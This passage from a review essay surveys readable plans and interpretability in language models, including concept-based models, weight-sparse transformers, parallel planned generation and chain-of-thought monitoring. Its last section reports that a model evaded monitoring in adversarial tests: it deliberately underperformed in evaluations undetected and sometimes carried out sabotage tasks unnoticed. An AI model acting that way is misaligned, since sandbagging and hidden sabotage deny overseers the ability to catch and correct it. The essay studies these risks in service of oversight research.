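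The descriptions often get the theme right but invent details, such as a specific king in a text about a dynasty. Dingeto changed individual claims in descriptions from a publicly released system of this kind. The rebuilt vectors scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), but changing a specific claim noticeably affected them for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test misses some real dependence on the claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose descriptions could be matched to the right hidden state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple linear probes classified the same states better.

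Unlike written plans, vectors can contain conclusions the model never puts into words. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B inferred attributes such as a blogger's age group or a book's period better from descriptions of its hidden states than from the text itself, for almost all of 32 ways of asking. When a vector is a strict bottleneck, it contains everything the planner passes to the realizer, even if current decoders can't recover all of it.

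### People using plans

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide the clearest case of people using decoded vectors to correct a model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions decoded from its vectors suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. These vectors were ordinary hidden states, not explicit plans. In the paper's benchmark for auditing models, AI agents investigated instead of people.

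People have also written and edited plans, as in Li and Hu's story chains and Narayan and colleagues' question-answer blueprints. Those experiments measured how the text changed but did not measure what people learned from reading a plan. *Using Base-LCM to Monitor LLMs* proposes predicting another model's later paragraphs as SONAR vectors to catch harmful output early. The predictions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.53 to the real paragraphs, and nobody tested whether that is close enough to recognize harmful content.

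None of these studies asked people to predict an unwritten text from its plan. An experiment could give one group the customer's instructions and another the instructions and the plan, then ask both what the letter will request and which details it will include. The difference in accuracy would measure how much the plan helps readers predict the letter. The experiment could also include some letters whose realizer did not follow the plan, to test whether readers can tell when not to trust it.

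## Scaling, cost and competition

A plan takes extra computation, so a developer who can drop it and sell a cheaper or slightly better model has a reason to do so. Developers are likely to keep readable plans only if, as models grow, the architecture keeps its advantage and the plans stay readable. NCP-ArchPreview provides evidence only about the architecture's advantage. It still outperformed an ordinary model at 8.9 billion parameters, though by a shrinking margin. Nobody has shown what its codes mean. Models built to be readable provide some evidence about both conditions.

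### Steerling-8B

Sun and colleagues added labelled concepts to a finished 8-billion-parameter model. The company Guide Labs trained a model of that size with concepts from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the result, Steerling-8B. Just before it predicts a token, the model rebuilds its hidden state as a sum of three parts:

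$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat k$ combines the vectors of about 33,000 labelled concepts, such as "state elections", $\hat u$ combines those of about 100,000 unlabelled concepts that the model learns itself, and ε is the remainder that neither captures. The final layer is linear, so anyone with the model can calculate exactly how much each concept adds to a token's score.

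Steerling-8B fills in blocks of 64 tokens by diffusion and recomputes these concepts as it goes. The concepts are not plans, because they aren't fixed before the text they describe. But the model gives some idea of the trade-offs of readable structure at this size. All the measurements below are Guide Labs' own.

The company claims that concepts add a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. It trained small models with and without concepts and fitted a power law to the best loss at each level of compute. If the penalty were fixed, the curves would fall at about the same rate. The fitted exponents are −0.060 for token-by-token models without concepts and −0.070 for those with them, and the gap is wider for diffusion models (−0.053 and −0.072). If these trends continued, the models with concepts would eventually overtake the others. A more likely explanation, given by Madsen and colleagues,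 is that the concept vectors overwhelm the smallest models, since they make up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and 4% in Steerling-8B. If so, the small models are a poor guide to the penalty at 8 billion parameters.

The table compares the full-size model with other organizations' models. The averages cover seven benchmarks and come from a summary on Guide Labs' website, also titled *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). The last column gives averages recalculated from the individual scores without the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K.

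| Model | Training compute | Average | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

Guide Labs says Steerling-8B beats models with comparable compute budgets. It does beat Llama 2 and DeepSeek, but only because of GSM8K, and Guide Labs added mathematics data late in training to raise that score. LLaDA, also a diffusion model, is 10 points ahead with about twice the compute. The models also differ in their training data, so the table can't show how much of any gap comes from the concepts.

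Labelling the data takes additional compute. Guide Labs labelled 1.24 trillion tokens with a program built on a 0.6-billion-parameter encoder. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, or 2% of the compute used for training. This is a small addition, but a competitor who trains an ordinary model doesn't have to build a list of concepts or label the data.

### Whether the concepts stay readable

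Guide Labs also claims that interpretability improves with scale, and four measures of it improved with compute in its small models. Three are close to what the training directly optimizes, and the fourth is a model judge's rating of how well each concept's vector matches its label.

The main training run of Steerling-8B was less encouraging. Although the share of each prediction that passes through the concepts rose from 0.62 to 0.85, after early improvements the model became slightly worse at detecting the labelled concepts, and the vectors matched their labels less well. In the last third of the run, the labelled and unlabelled concepts also began carrying overlapping information. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to changes in the training schedule. They report no sign of it in their smaller tests, so small tests can miss faults that a readable design develops at a larger size. A revised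 loss later reduced the overlap.

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from concepts. That figure includes unlabelled concepts, so the share a person could read is smaller. Removing ε during training would have raised the figure to 100%. Madsen and colleagues tried this at a smaller scale but kept ε because the model lost too much capability without it.

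A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts don't cause its decisions. The vectors do affect the output, because the final layer uses them, but it is unclear whether each vector represents only the labelled concept, which is the problem of leakage again. In a test near the end of the main run, Madsen and colleagues pushed the model towards 72 chosen concepts. About a third of the concepts never became active, however hard they pushed. Naming the concept in the prompt balanced relevance and fluency better. They then added training for this kind of control.

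### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI has built models that people can follow in much finer detail, but they require far more computing power. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, a researcher can trace how the model performs a simple task. One model used just nine connections to close a string with the right quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string.

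Averaged over a set of simple tasks, the parts of a weight-sparse model needed for each task were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same loss. But weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of equal capability. Gao and colleagues conclude that building interpretable frontier models this way is infeasible. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3 (2020) and to use weight-sparse models to study ordinary ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually, again in small models.

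### Pressures against a readable plan

Steerling-8B kept its bypass for a general reason. Let θ be the weights of the planner and realizer and φ the weights of a bypass, with φ = 0 when the bypass is closed. Then

$$\min_{\theta,\phi} L(\theta, \phi) \;\le\; \min_{\theta} L(\theta, 0)$$

Adding a bypass to a model can't raise its lowest possible training loss, because the model can leave the bypass unused. If the bypass carries useful information that the plan lacks, end-to-end training will tend to make the model use it. Developers can limit this by penalizing use of the bypass or by blocking it at random during training. Guide Labs blocked its bypass, ε, 10% of the time at first and 30% later. But if these restrictions make the model less capable, a competitor who doesn't impose them can gain an advantage.

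Existing hardware and software also favor ordinary transformers, because years of work have gone into making them fast and learning how to train them. Gao and colleagues doubt that networks with scattered zeros can ever run as efficiently as ordinary ones. Guide Labs had to choose many training settings without established defaults. One of these, a schedule for masking words, had looked slightly better in small tests but was too aggressive in the full run, and the model lost about a quarter of its best score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

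Reasoning in vectors may also take less compute than reasoning in words, because a vector can carry far more information to the next step than a single token can. It took less compute in the small models that Hwang, Jeon and colleagues tested, but it is unclear whether a frontier model would save as much.

### Writing the parts in parallel

Plans can also make text generation more efficient. The chunk and sentence models save computation by working on shorter sequences, although their larger units are mostly not plans. A written outline can instead save time, because it lets a system write several parts of the text at once. Skeleton-of-Thought, a 2024 system, prompts a model to list points, extracts them with a simple text-matching program and expands them all in parallel.

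*Planned Diffusion* trains a 7-billion-parameter model to mark the parts itself. The plan gives each part a topic of at most three words and an approximate length. The plan for the refund letter might be "delivery facts, 30 tokens", "refund request, 40 tokens" and "reply date, 10 tokens". Diffusion then fills in all three parts together. The plan can also include a marker that makes later parts wait for earlier ones, which would help if the reply date depended on something in the second paragraph.

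An ordinary model needs one step per token, or 80 for this letter. With a plan of |z| tokens and parts of lengths $l_1, \dots, l_K$, the number of steps is about

$$|z| + \max_k l_k$$

If the plan takes 20 tokens, the letter needs 60 steps. The reduction in steps is greater for longer answers with parts of similar length. On 805 test prompts, the average number of steps fell from 367 to 160.

The table shows the actual speeds. The win rate, adjusted for length, is how often a model judge preferred each method's answers to the best ordinary model's.

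| Method | Win rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 50.0% | 1 |
| Planned Diffusion | 49.2% | 1.27 |
| Planned Diffusion, parts can't see one another | 44.6% | 1.81 |
| Diffusion without a plan | 52.6% | 0.04 |

The speedup is smaller than the reduction in steps, because each step does more work and the model can reuse less of its earlier computation. Skeleton-of-Thought was slightly faster than Planned Diffusion in the same tests, but its answers were much worse.

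The readable part of the plan mattered for quality. When the researchers removed the topics and retrained the model with only the lengths and markers, the win rate fell from 46.7% to 23.3% (both versions had less training than those in the table). They didn't test whether a numbered code could replace the words. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) places Planned Diffusion in a wider project where models organize their own parallel writing and manage their own memory.

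This gives developers a commercial reason to keep a short written plan, but mainly for answers that divide into independent parts, such as lists. Stories and long arguments have fewer such parts, although they are where a plan would most improve coherence.

### Written reasoning as the nearest deployed case

Many deployed models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works and why it might stop working. Its many co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

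In a transformer, information moves from earlier layers to later ones. To use a result from a late layer as input to an early one, the model has to write it down as a token. A long enough chain of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the written text. This text is usually readable because the model first learned to write from human language. On easier tasks, the model doesn't need to write down its reasoning but often does anyway.

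Korbak and colleagues identify several developments that could make a model's written reasoning harder to read or less accurate. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep the reasoning legible. Rewarding short or inoffensive reasoning could make the text a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer. New architectures that reason in vectors might not need words. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also warns about changes in training and architecture, and proposes inexpensive tests of whether the reasoning is legible and covers what matters. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers publish such measurements and consider them when choosing an architecture or deciding whether to release a model. They don't ask for a firm commitment to keep reasoning readable, because other safety methods might turn out to be better.

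Just over a year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's system card, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, calls the drop "substantial". Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. It notes that the evidence comes largely from such adversarial tests and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

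The cause is uncertain. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets a model repeat hidden computation without writing words. OpenAI's overview doesn't mention this. If the report is correct, Astra uses the kind of architecture that Korbak and colleagues warned about. Gizmodo points out that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki co-authored their paper.

OpenAI still calls preserving monitorability a "core goal" of its research. In August 2026, it said it was expanding its monitoring of written reasoning. It now also monitors Astra whenever customers use the model with tools, which it says takes significant compute. This monitoring becomes less useful for catching misbehaviour when the reasoning is harder to read, so a developer that relies on it has a practical incentive to keep the reasoning readable. But that incentive was not strong enough to stop OpenAI from releasing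 Astra despite the decline in monitorability.

Plans made of sentence vectors would be less likely to stay readable than written reasoning. A planner can pass a vector directly to the next step without putting it into words, so the plan is readable only if the developer builds and maintains a decoder for it. OpenAI's overview of Astra describes written reasoning and doesn't mention sentence plans. Meta built the Large Concept Model, but that model's successor went back to generating text one token at a time. Frontier developers publish few details of their architectures, so some may use sentence plans without saying so.
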